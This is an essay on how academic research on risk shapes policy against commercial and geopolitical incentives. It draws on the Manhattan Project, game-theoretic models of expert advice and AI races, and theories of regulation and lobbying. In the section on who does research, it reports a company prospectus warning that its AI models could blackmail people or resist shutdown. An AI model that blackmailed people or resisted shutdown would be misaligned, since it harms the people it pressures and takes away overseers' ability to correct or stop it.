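# How Far Academic Research on Risk Shapes Policy Against Commercial and Geopolitical Incentives

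## What it means for research to shape policy

Governments fund, commission and receive research on dangers such as drugs, pollutants, weapons and software, and they act on some of it. Acting is hardest when it would reduce a firm's profits or a state's lead over a rival. This difficulty is acute for artificial intelligence (AI), because the companies and governments that receive warnings about it also expect to gain from it.

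The US government acted on research into whether an atomic bomb could work, but rejected scientists' advice on how to use it. In July 1941 Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's defence research, received a draft report on the bomb's feasibility from a British committee codenamed MAUD. On 9 October he took the findings to President Roosevelt, who told him to proceed with research and development as fast as he could (Department of Energy, *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*). In June 1945 *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written by seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island before any use against Japan. Ten days later the Interim Committee, the officials advising on the matter, settled on using it as soon as possible and without warning (Department of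 Energy, *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*).

The officials who decided to use the atomic bomb sided with some physicists against others. Four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, had told the same Interim Committee that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use," though they acknowledged that their colleagues were divided (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*). This complicates the idea that states listen to scientists who offer them power and ignore those who ask for restraint. Roosevelt took the advice he received in 1941, but that does not by itself prove that the advice is why the United States built the bomb.

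### Kinds of use

The usual terms for how research shapes policy come from American studies of federal officials in the 1970s. Alkin and King (2016), in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, trace them to 1977, when Robert Rich separated knowledge for action from knowledge for understanding and Karin Knorr added a third category.

*Instrumental use* means that research changes a particular decision. Roosevelt's go-ahead of October 1941 is a fair example, since he gave it at the meeting where Bush presented research findings to him.

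*Conceptual use* means that research changes how officials understand a problem, often years before any decision. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned Roosevelt that recent research on uranium might lead to a weapon. Roosevelt's only immediate step was to set up a committee, but he now believed that the country could not let Hitler alone have such bombs. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) calls his approval of uranium research that October "merely the first decision among many".

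*Symbolic use* means citing research to justify a decision already made on other grounds. Knorr also applied the term to officials announcing a study to appear active while they put off action. For example, a ministry might order a review of a pesticide to avoid banning it this year.

These kinds of use overlap. Alkin and King quote an example from Donald Pelz, who reviewed the early studies: evidence that confirms an official's own judgement is used conceptually, but the use becomes symbolic once the official shows it to a legislature to win an argument. The Interim Committee had recommended dropping the bomb before the four physicists sent in their opinion. That opinion may have reassured the members or helped them argue against the dissenters in Chicago, but it probably did not change their minds.

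The conceptual category has a worse problem. In *The Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry repeats Rich's later complaint that conceptual and symbolic use can serve as catch-alls. A researcher whose work had no visible effect can always suppose that it influenced officials' thinking in some way. To support that claim, one would want to find the idea in officials' own papers, dated before the decision, and to know where they got it.

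In 1979 the sociologist Carol Weiss drew a fuller map. She described seven models of how research meets policy, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises from her article of the same name. Her problem-solving model, where officials lack some piece of information and research supplies it, corresponds to instrumental use. Her "enlightenment" model corresponds to conceptual use: ideas and ways of looking at a problem filter through the informed public until officials think in those terms without recalling any one study. Two more models lie close to symbolic use. In the political model people whose minds are made up take research as ammunition, and in the tactical model an agency funds studies to deflect criticism or to borrow the prestige of well-known scholars. (The remaining three concern how knowledge arises and circulates more than what officials do with it.)

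Weiss noticed that, in the political model, research has a better chance of changing the outcome when people already support its conclusions, which the word "symbolic" tends to obscure. A senator who always opposed a technology may use a study to persuade six colleagues who had no view, in which case the study mattered regardless of the senator's motives.

Weiss was pessimistic about direct effects. For a commissioned study to settle a decision, the decision must be well defined, and officials must have the authority to make it. The issue must depend on information, someone must have identified what information is missing, and the research must fit the choice at hand. The findings must be clear and strong, arrive in time, make sense to their readers, and not conflict with strong political interests. Research that opposes a commercial or geopolitical incentive fails the last condition almost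 by definition. On Weiss's account, instrumental use should therefore be rare in these cases, and any influence should come slowly or through partisans.

Weiss's account should be applied with caution because she was writing about social science. Officials have less room to dispute an estimate of how much uranium a bomb needs than a study of school reform. Research on AI risk contains both kinds of evidence, since it includes measurements of what existing models do and forecasts that nobody can check yet. Research that shapes policy can also make it worse because, as Weiss warned, the enlightenment route carries false generalisations as readily as true ones and favours sensational claims.

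### Four points of entry

A policy passes through several stages, and research can matter at one and fail at the next.

A risk first has to get onto the *agenda*, meaning officials start to treat it as something a government might deal with. Someone then has to draft the *wording*, which sets out definitions, numbers and duties. For instance, an AI law must state which models it covers, and one way is to set a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Few people outside research can propose such a number and defend it. *Adoption* follows, by vote or signature. *Enforcement* comes last and needs an agency whose staff can tell whether a company has complied.

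British government departments ask researchers for different things at different stages. *Overton Engage* (Wincott, Jaso Tamame and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of public invitations to academics. Departments publish lists of "areas of research interest" to signal what they will want to know in the longer term, which is part of setting the agenda. Consultations ask for comment on a specific proposal, so they mostly affect its wording. The team compared 5,059 British invitations with papers from British universities and found at least one close match for 97.3% of them. This suggests that a shortage of relevant research is seldom the obstacle, at least in Britain. The matching software compares only topics, so the result doesn't measure influence, and the people who built the database also ran the test.

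Opposition probably grows as a policy moves from the agenda to a binding rule. A company loses little when a ministry puts a risk on its agenda, but may lose a product when a rule takes effect. Research therefore probably has the most influence at the agenda stage and less as the losses to companies become definite. The wording of a rule attracts little public attention, which helps experts but also helps lobbyists, because a small change to a definition can exempt a company from a law it never openly opposed.

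Adopting a policy can also have little effect on decisions. In 1965 the US Congress required school districts that took certain federal money to evaluate the programmes they spent it on. The districts complied, but Alkin and King write that many of the evaluations went unused. The belief that evidence should guide schooling had reached the agenda, the text and the statute book, but the people with power over the programmes mostly ignored the results.

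### What would have happened otherwise

*Counterfactual influence* is the difference between what a government decided and what it would have decided without the research. It is easy to overrate. If a law passes with probability p₁ given the research and p₀ without it, the influence of the research is p₁ − p₀.

In a hypothetical case, an AI law has a 60% chance of passing without a piece of research (p₀) and a 70% chance with it (p₁), so the research has ten percentage points of influence. If the law passes, the chance that it passed *because of* the research is (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, or one in seven, assuming the research did not also lose the law support it would otherwise have had. An observer who credits the research when such a law passes will therefore be wrong six times out of seven. If the law fails, the research had the same influence, but probably nobody will write about it.

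Nobody observes p₀. Research can also change the date of a decision, or a clause in it, without changing whether it happens, and adopting a rule three years earlier may be very valuable. People who claim that research influenced policy tend to make one of three mistakes.

The 1941 example is weakened by the possibility that the decision was coming anyway, since the advice and the geopolitical incentive both favored it. Washington feared a German bomb before Bush read the British draft, and by the time Roosevelt sent his handwritten "OK" in January 1942, the country was at war. Still, the research plausibly brought the decision forward. Only days before the draft arrived, Bush had read an American academy's report on the same subject and found it disappointing, according to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*. The fear of Germany had presumably not changed in those few days, but the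 British findings were different, and Bush took them to the president. Whether the United States would eventually have built a bomb without the British research is much harder to tell.

Researchers also claim credit for policy, since universities and institutes like to show their funders a law they helped bring about. Officials have a reason to give them that credit, because a decision looks better with science behind it. The two groups' accounts may therefore agree for reasons unrelated to what happened. Drafts and minutes from before the outcome was known are better evidence, as is testimony from opponents, who gain nothing by crediting the researchers.

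The last trap is selective memory. Weiss thought that most studies come and go "without leaving any discernible mark", and historians seldom write about such studies. Alkin and King mention one exception, from nineteenth-century Boston, which tested a sample of its pupils but gave up after two years because nobody used the results. People also tend to remember warnings that came true. Franck and colleagues correctly foresaw a nuclear arms race, which is a large part of why people still read them. An equally eloquent warning about something that never happened would be forgotten, whether or not the government had listened. A fair test would start from a list of warnings compiled before the outcomes were known, but such lists are scarce.

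### The two incentives

A *commercial incentive* is the gain that a firm, its investors or a government's economy expects from developing or selling a technology. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720–740 billion on capital investment in 2026, by Fitzgerald's count in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The total covers everything these companies build, but most of the recent money went on chips and data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Ukrainian report that relays the *Financial Times*. It adds that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more cash in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. A year earlier, they had brought in $36.4 billion more than they spent. Companies in that position need their products to sell, and a rule that delays a product also delays the return on their investment.

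Revenue has also begun to arrive. Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), has filed to sell shares to the public. According to press reports collected in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), it took in $33.24 billion in the nine months to the end of September 2026, about half of it in the last three months, and has committed to pay nearly a trillion dollars for computing power.

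A *geopolitical incentive* is the gain in power or security that a state expects from having a technology before its rivals, or from denying it to them. One can see it in what governments give up for it. US export rules forbid the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese firms but still allow those firms to use such chips remotely, as LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), an Italian news report, explains. Washington gives up sales by American companies to hold back a rival, so here the geopolitical incentive outweighs the commercial one. Because the two can conflict, one of them may favor a restriction that a study recommends. If the restriction then passes, it is very hard to tell how much the study contributed.

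### Who does the research

Much of the evidence on AI risk comes from outside universities, despite what the term "academic research" suggests, mostly because university researchers lack access to the necessary resources and models. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* describes a *Science* article in which Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argue that industry increasingly dominates computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. University researchers can usually publish what they like, but they rarely see a frontier model before its release and could not afford to train one.

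Independent institutes fall somewhere in between. Some are nonprofits, such as METR in the United States, and others belong to governments, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. They do not sell the AI models they test, but they often depend on developers for access to the models, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with those developers.

Researchers at AI developers see the most, including models that the public never will, and their employers decide what gets published. Their warnings deserve extra weight when they go against the company's interests, which not all of them do. According to a summary that Tsai reproduces, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models could blackmail people or resist shutdown. But American law requires companies to disclose their risks to investors, and disclosure offers some protection against later lawsuits, so a warning of this kind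 takes little sacrifice.

Who produced the research matters when judging its influence on policy. If a legislature writes a rule around a test that a developer designed, research has shaped policy, but so has the regulated industry. Outsiders can find this hard to distinguish from regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry instead of the public. A milder form of the problem arises when developers fund research at universities and institutes.

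Since no method observes p₀ directly, each kind of evidence answers a smaller question.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Formal theory | When would a self-interested listener act on a warning that is costly to heed? |
| Histories of nuclear physicists and arms-control scholars | By what route did advice reach a decision, and what stood in its way? |
| Cases of research against an industry | Under what conditions did regulation follow when firms stood to lose? |
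| Experiments on officials | Does giving officials a finding change what they believe or do? |
| Citation counts and public comments | Which research do policy documents cite, and whose comments do final rules reflect? |
| Studies of funding and lobbying | Who pays for the research, and who else is pressing the same officials? |
| AI rules traced to their sources | Which provisions began in research, and which of them survived the bargaining? |
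| The order of events in 2026 | Did governments move after the research, or only after the incidents? |

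## What theory predicts when the listener gains by ignoring the warning

A government may ignore a warning because it does not believe the scientists. It may also believe them but carry on because a rival state would gain if it stopped, or because the firms that profit have more influence over legislators than the scientists do. Economists and political scientists have developed separate theories for these cases, which imply different advice for a researcher who wants governments to act.

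### Whether officials believe the scientists

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an expert can tell a listener who wants something slightly different. The expert knows a fact that the listener needs, sends a message that the listener cannot check, and faces no penalty for exaggerating. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*. Crawford and Sobel proved that the expert will in effect report only which of several intervals contains the truth.

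Suppose the severity of a danger, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 (harmless) and 1 (catastrophic). An official picks a level of restriction and wants it to equal θ. A scientist wants a slightly higher level, θ + b, where b is the scientist's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the restriction chosen and the one they wanted, the usual textbook form, as in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*. If the official took every report at face value, a scientist who knew that θ was 0.5 would report 0.5 + b. The official would expect this, so exact reports cannot be credible.

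Broad categories can be credible because a scientist who exaggerates by a whole category makes the official react more strongly than even the scientist wants. The official responds to each category with its midpoint. At the boundary between two categories, the scientist must be equally happy with either response, which requires each category to be 4b wider than the one below it. If the narrowest category has width x, then N categories fill a scale of length 1 when Nx + 2N(N−1)b = 1. Since x must be positive, N categories are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1.

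With b = 0.1, that expression is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the scientist can send at most two. The boundary between them is at θ = 0.3. An official who hears "low" restricts the technology by 0.15, and one who hears "high" restricts it by 0.65. A scientist who knows that θ is exactly 0.3 would like a restriction of 0.4, halfway between those two levels, and so has no reason to prefer either message. The table shows how quickly the advice becomes less informative as the bias grows, measured by how much the advice reduces the official's average squared error.

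| Bias b | Distinct messages | Boundaries | Reduction in the official's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

When b is 0.25 or more, the official believes nothing the scientist says. This hurts the scientist too, because a badly informed official also misses the level the scientist wanted.

Officials who suspect a scientist of favoring restriction can learn little from that scientist's warning about how bad things are, because at b = 0.1 the message "high" covers seven tenths of the scale. Reassurance from the same scientist is much more precise.

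The official can also create the bias, because it is the gap between what the official and the scientist want. For example, a ministry that expects large tax revenues from AI might want restriction of θ − 0.2. A scientist with no stake, who wants exactly θ, would then be 0.2 away from the ministry and could convey only about a quarter of what there is to know. Commercial and geopolitical incentives can therefore make an honest warning less credible to the people who most need it, even before they consider whether to act on it.

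A small gap also doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen. Lecture slides from Columbia University state the theorem that if N messages are possible, so is any smaller number, including one. If officials ignore all advice, scientists have no reason to choose their words carefully, which makes the officials right to ignore them.

Much research is not cheap talk, however. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the listener can verify claims, so experts can withhold findings but not fake them. In those models, an official who knows that a company tested its product but hears nothing about the result should suspect it was bad. Tests of existing AI models are close to this case when other laboratories can repeat them. A forecast of what models will do in ten years is much closer to cheap talk, and its reception will depend on who makes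 it.

Scientists also choose what to investigate, which can reverse the result about alarms. Pei (2015), in *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, showed that an expert who must spend effort or money to gather information before advising passes all of it on. In his version of the example above, an expert who favors more restriction can be *more* precise when recommending heavy restriction. So the claim that alarms from committed scientists carry little information depends on assuming that they know the truth without having to investigate, which is true of few researchers.

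An experiment could test the main prediction by giving officials the same uncheckable warning, either from a scientist they consider neutral or from a known campaigner for restriction. If both groups changed their minds equally, bias would not work as Crawford and Sobel supposed. It would also count against the theory if officials discounted a campaigner's repeatable measurements as much as the campaigner's forecasts. But even if the results supported the theory, they would show only how the warning affected officials' beliefs. In the model, an informed official does whatever seems best, which may mean continuing as before.

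### Racing against a rival state

Suppose two states each decide whether to race for a dangerous technology, and both believe the same scientists about the danger. If both race, each gains 10. If only one races, it gains 30 and the other loses 20. If both hold back, each gets 0. In a disaster, each would lose 1,000. The probability of a disaster is p if both race and 0.8p if only one does. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI.

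| p | Both race | One races alone (racer, other) | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 each | 26, −24 | 0 each |
| 2% | −10 each | 14, −36 | 0 each |
| 5% | −40 each | −10, −60 | 0 each |

At 0.5%, racing is best for each state whatever the other does, and both come out ahead. At 2%, the states are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where racing is still best for each whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. At 5%, they are in an *assurance game*, where each prefers to do what it expects the other to do. If the other holds back, holding back brings 0 and racing brings −10; if the other races, holding back brings −60 and racing brings −40.

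The game changes from the first kind to the second when p passes 1%, and to an assurance game at 3.75%. A state would hold back against a rival that raced only if p were above 15%. Between 1% and 15%, a warning can be true, and both governments can believe it, without changing what either should do if it expects the other to race. A finding that raised the agreed estimate fourfold, from 0.5% to 2%, would not change what either government did, and an observer would probably conclude that they had not listened.

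A finding that raised the estimate from 2% to 5% would make restraint possible, but only with enough trust. By these numbers, a state that accepts the 5% estimate should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above two thirds. *Verification*, the methods by which each party to an agreement checks that the others keep it, can raise that confidence. Once governments accept that the danger is about 5%, research on how to inspect data centres or detect a secret training run may therefore do more for restraint than another study of the danger. Evidence of a greater danger would still help, since at 10% a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is above one sixth.

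Both governments also have to believe the warning. If one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 2%, the second will race regardless, and the first should then race too. Persuading one government achieves nothing in this example unless that government can persuade its rival. At 2%, even perfect inspection isn't enough on its own, because a state that sees its rival hold back still gains by racing. An agreement would also need a penalty for cheating, such as the other side resuming the race.

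These conclusions depend on the numbers used. The figure of 0.8p means that one state's restraint removes only a fifth of the danger. If it removed 70%, states that estimate the danger at 5% would each want to hold back if the other raced and race if the other held back, so the contest would be over which one gives way. Research is therefore worthwhile on how much one country can reduce the danger by stopping alone. The value of the prize also merits research, because if a study showed that racing alone was worth 12 instead of 30, states that estimate the danger at 2% would move from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game without changing that estimate.

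*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a related race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When µ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

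Suppose the n teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, it raises that chance by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. It also adds ε/n to its chance of causing a disaster. These effects balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and cause a disaster half the time, while five teams cause one 80% of the time. Halving e, the enmity between the teams, removes the risk in the two-team case because both then choose full safety.

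Information about capability makes this race more dangerous. Take two fully hostile teams and µ = 2. By the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, the risk is zero if the teams know nothing about capability, 33% if each knows its own, and 42% if each knows both. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. (Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge in some cases, when enmity is low and skill matters little.)

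This result does not mean that warnings backfire, because everyone in the model already knows how dangerous it is to skimp on safety and scientists have nothing to add. The two models suggest that studies of how dangerous a technology is can make restraint easier, while studies that rank developers by capability can make the race worse. Some tests of AI models produce both kinds of information. Verification has the same problem, because inspectors who check whether a rival is keeping an agreement may also learn how close it is to winning.

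The race theory would be wrong about a government that stopped for years while believing its rival was going ahead and the danger was moderate. It would also be wrong about two governments that agreed the danger was large, could check each other reliably and kept racing anyway. Both tests require evidence of what the governments believed at the time. Without it, a defender of the theory can explain any outcome by assuming that p was low when governments raced and high when they paused.

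### Regulation that the industry wants

Each state in that example gains or loses as a whole. Within a country, the profits from a technology go to a few firms while the risk falls on everyone. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that such firms usually get the rules they want. He wrote that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry", which benefits from how officials design and run it.

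His explanation depends on who finds it worthwhile to pay attention. By his account, quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, but each voter lost too little to study the matter, while the refiners gained enough to campaign against any representative who opposed them. Parties need votes and money, and an industry can supply both. It asks for favors such as subsidies, curbs on substitute products, help in fixing prices and, above all, barriers to new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

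Stigler tested the idea on weight limits for trucks, which American states set in the early 1930s as trucks began to take freight from the railways. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so competed less with trucks, and where the roads were good. The data fitted these predictions, and the three factors explained half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, though only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. In a second test, on when states began to license eleven occupations, over half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and Stigler conceded that the results were "not robust".

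On this view, scientists who warn officials about an industry's product would be wasting their time. Economists had long denounced the federal transport regulator for favouring railways, and Stigler thought it futile to "preach to the commissioners". Reformers would have to change the regulator's political support and reward its members for something other than serving the industry. Research might still help by showing an organised group that it was losing money. In the licensing data, states with many livestock farmers, who would have paid the higher fees, licensed veterinarians later.

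The theory suggests that AI safety rules will pass when established developers can tolerate them and newcomers cannot. Dickinson makes this argument about large technology companies in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). But a rule can protect both the public and established firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's example of American drug approval, where large companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones. An advantage for large firms is therefore weak evidence that the danger was a pretext.

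Stigler observed that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does, so he did not think that regulation always favors the largest firms. Under the oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily needs, and the largest only 3.8%. Later readers applied the term "regulatory capture" to his article, which never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

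It is harder to say what evidence would count against the theory. Stigler admitted that some rules plainly hurt the industry they cover, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but added that his theory explained those too. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses. The theory is testable only if someone names the winners before the vote. A strict rule would be strong evidence against the theory if every large firm opposed it, it helped no rival industry, and an agency enforced it for years. So would an AI law that the largest developers tried to stop, if its compute threshold put costly duties on them and exempted their smaller competitors.

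### Help for legislators who already agree

Stigler's account does not easily explain why legislators listen to groups that have neither votes nor money to offer. Think tanks and consumer groups of this kind regularly testify to the US Congress, and legislators' offices sometimes seek them out. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) proposed an explanation that gives research a larger role. They argued that lobbyists mostly give free labour and information to legislators who already agree with them, rather than buying legislators or changing their minds.

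The argument starts with legislators, who must work to influence policy but have too little time and too few staff to do so on every issue they care about. Suppose a lobbyist who knows one issue well brings a sympathetic legislator a good idea for an amendment. The legislator tells an assistant to drop other work and develop it, and the lobbyist helps with the details, the speech and the search for allies. The legislator now does more on that issue and probably less on something else. Hall and Deardorff compare the lobbyist's help to a *matching grant*, in which the donor gives more as the recipient contributes more.

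The comparison matters because legislators can divert help that comes without such a condition. If a lobbyist writes a speech that the legislator was going to give anyway, the legislator can spend most of the time saved on other issues. The theory therefore predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, who will put the most effort into the shared cause, and especially on those with large staffs or control of a committee. It also predicts that they will leave opponents alone and seldom approach the undecided.

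Earlier scholars had repeatedly found lobbyists talking to legislators who already agreed with them, which was puzzling because those visits would be pointless if lobbying worked by persuasion. Vote-buying doesn't fit the evidence well either. Hall and Deardorff cite a careful study in which farm groups had apparently bought votes on the 1985 farm bill for only $180 each in extra donations, and they suggest that this price is implausibly low.

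This theory is more hopeful than Stigler's view for researchers with a warning. They need a legislator who already worries about the problem and lacks the staff to draft a bill, but they don't need to change anyone's mind or have money for campaigns. Public-interest groups also have some advantage in this work, since their research tends to get better press coverage than a company's. However, companies can help their own allies in the same way, usually with more lobbyists, and the theory predicts how hard a legislator will work, not whether a bill will pass.

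The cheap-talk model also predicts that officials will listen to people who share their aims, because a small bias allows more precise messages. Seeing lobbyists with their allies cannot therefore decide between the two theories. A better test would give briefings to randomly chosen legislators whose positions were already on record. Hall and Deardorff would expect supporters to work harder on the issue with the same opinions as before, and the undecided to do no more than they had been doing. If the briefings left supporters' efforts unchanged, or regularly drew undecided legislators into the work, the theory would be wrong about how research enters a legislature. (Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes do try to change minds, under conditions they consider relatively uncommon.)

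### When officials do not know what they want

In the theories so far, everyone knows their own interests. But Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, argued that on technical problems officials often cannot tell what would serve their country, let alone how to get it. They then turn to an *epistemic community*, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim. In Haas's example, economists as a whole are a profession, while Keynesian economists may form an epistemic community.

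Such experts can tell officials the likely results of each course of action, who will win or lose, and how one problem affects another. This may change what a government thinks its interests are. In the race example, the experts could persuade a state that a lead is worth less than it had assumed. If the same network advises the rival government, both may revise their aims in the same direction, which makes agreement easier. Emanuel Adler's study in the same issue makes this kind of claim about American arms-control experts and the Soviet Union.

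Haas thought officials often need a crisis before they ask for help, because habit otherwise keeps them from noticing how little they understand. A crisis also makes power politics harder, since leaders cannot tell who their allies will be. Research can occasionally cause the crisis, when a finding reaches the news and alarms both the public and ministers.

Haas also described limits to experts' influence. How far a state follows its experts depends strongly on the distribution of power between states. In a study of economic planning after the Second World War, John Ikenberry found that expert agreement mattered only in areas away from the main political fights. When evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics tends to decide the issue. Research on AI risk has this weakness, because AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and what would cause it. Some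 groups of AI researchers may be epistemic communities in Haas's sense, but the field as a whole is not.

Officials may also consult experts only for show, or to have someone to blame if a policy fails. Haas allows for both, but adds that experts consulted for these reasons sometimes end up shaping the policy. That makes his theory hard to refute, since sincere and cynical requests for advice can both count as the start of expert influence.

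Haas describes the cleanest test, which is to compare what officials believed and did before and after the experts became active, and to compare countries where such a network was active with countries where it was not. If similar countries adopted the same policy at the same time with and without the experts, the experts probably made little difference. The theory would also be weaker if governments listened only to networks whose advice matched their existing aims. Scholars have made fewer of these comparisons than one would hope. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the concept had evolved little since 1992 and that research on it had focused narrowly on scientists and relied on single cases. Evidence from single cases is especially prone to selective memory.

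Haas's point about crises raises a question of timing, which the political scientist John Kingdon had addressed in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon described three processes that run mostly independently. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, perhaps because of an accident or a worsening statistic. Specialists develop and revise proposals, often for years before anyone asks for them. Meanwhile, elections, public opinion and pressure from organised groups change what politicians are willing to do. Major change becomes likely when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political moment coincide, an opening Kingdon called a *policy window*. It closes quickly, so the advocates who succeed are usually those with a proposal ready.

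On this account, a warning that officials ignore for years may still determine what they eventually do. An accident can make a government act against a powerful industry, at least briefly, but the government still has to work out what to write into the law. Research would then affect a policy's content more than its chances of passing. A researcher who accepted this would spend the years between accidents drafting definitions, thresholds and tests that officials could use in a hurry.

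Kingdon and Haas both expect research to matter after a shock, but for different reasons. Haas expects officials to learn from experts and change what they want as a result. Kingdon holds that officials may learn very little, because sponsors attach existing proposals to whatever problem has just appeared. Dated documents can help show which account fits a given case. If a law passed after an accident copies a draft written years earlier for another purpose, that supports Kingdon's account. Haas's account fits better if officials' own papers show them adopting a new explanation of the danger and then asking for measures that follow from it.

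The weak point of Kingdon's theory is that anyone can identify a policy window after a law has passed. To test the theory fairly, researchers would list AI proposals, record which ones already had a finished draft, and then wait for an accident nobody had planned for. The theory would fail if governments adopted proposals with finished drafts no more often than those without, or if they passed equally large changes in periods with no accident, election or shift in public opinion.

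## Physicists and the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949

Between 1939 and 1949, physicists tried at least eight times to influence what governments did with nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that powers an atomic bomb. They asked governments to build weapons or to hold them back, and often the same physicists did both. Many of the documents are now public, so readers can compare the physicists' requests with what officials told each other in private.

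### Szilard's secrecy campaign and the letter to Roosevelt

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. He patented the idea and gave the patent to the British navy to keep it secret. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that this had almost no effect on later events. When news of fission spread in January 1939, Szilard feared a German bomb and asked other physicists to stop publishing on the subject.

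Physicists who kept their fission results secret stood to lose credit for their discoveries. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused to withhold his, and on 22 April 1939 his team published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, by Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes how Leo Szilard then found a way for physicists to keep results secret without losing credit. They would submit papers as usual, which would record who had been first, and editors would hold back the dangerous ones. Some journals agreed.

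Secrecy kept some useful results from Germany. Enrico Fermi withheld his finding that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite wrongly and came to depend on heavy water, which was scarce and easy to attack. Ord adds, however, that Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite and the Germans seem not to have noticed. But secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists. According to Aidinoff and Kaiser, they saw that American papers on fission had become rare, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to pursue one.

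Szilard's other project that year was the letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons*, the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's career for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, doubted this. She concluded that the uranium committee Roosevelt set up in response probably did not cause American work to accelerate later. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions, which it says nobody had separately vetted.

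Ord gives details that support her. The committee had little money, and its head, Lyman Briggs, filed away the British MAUD report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British project, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results, and both men then lobbied for a full programme. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the bomb in the last three years of the war as in the three before.

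Grace's verdict on the secrecy campaign was also mixed. The campaign probably slowed the German project somewhat, but this may not have mattered, because that project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. Grace's findings support Szilard's reputation for foreseeing a dangerous technology much better than his reputation for reducing the risk.

The letter asked for something the American government could easily want. Restricted Data's *bad history meets bad journalism* (2015) notes that the scientists who lobbied for a bomb believed they were in a race with Germany. The first step also cost very little. Even so, the government took two years to commit itself.

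### Bohr's proposal to tell the Soviet Union

By 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr was worried about a postwar arms race. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating international control before one began. His July 1944 memorandum did not explain how inspections would work or what would happen to existing weapons. He met Churchill in May and Roosevelt in August, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

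Churchill rejected the idea outright. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, while Zaidi and Dafoe say that Bohr left their meeting believing he had, but had little effect except to suggest that he might be a security risk. The papers from that September support the second account. *Bush's Memo of Conference* records that Roosevelt was "very much disturbed in regard to security" and wanted to know whether Bohr was trusted.

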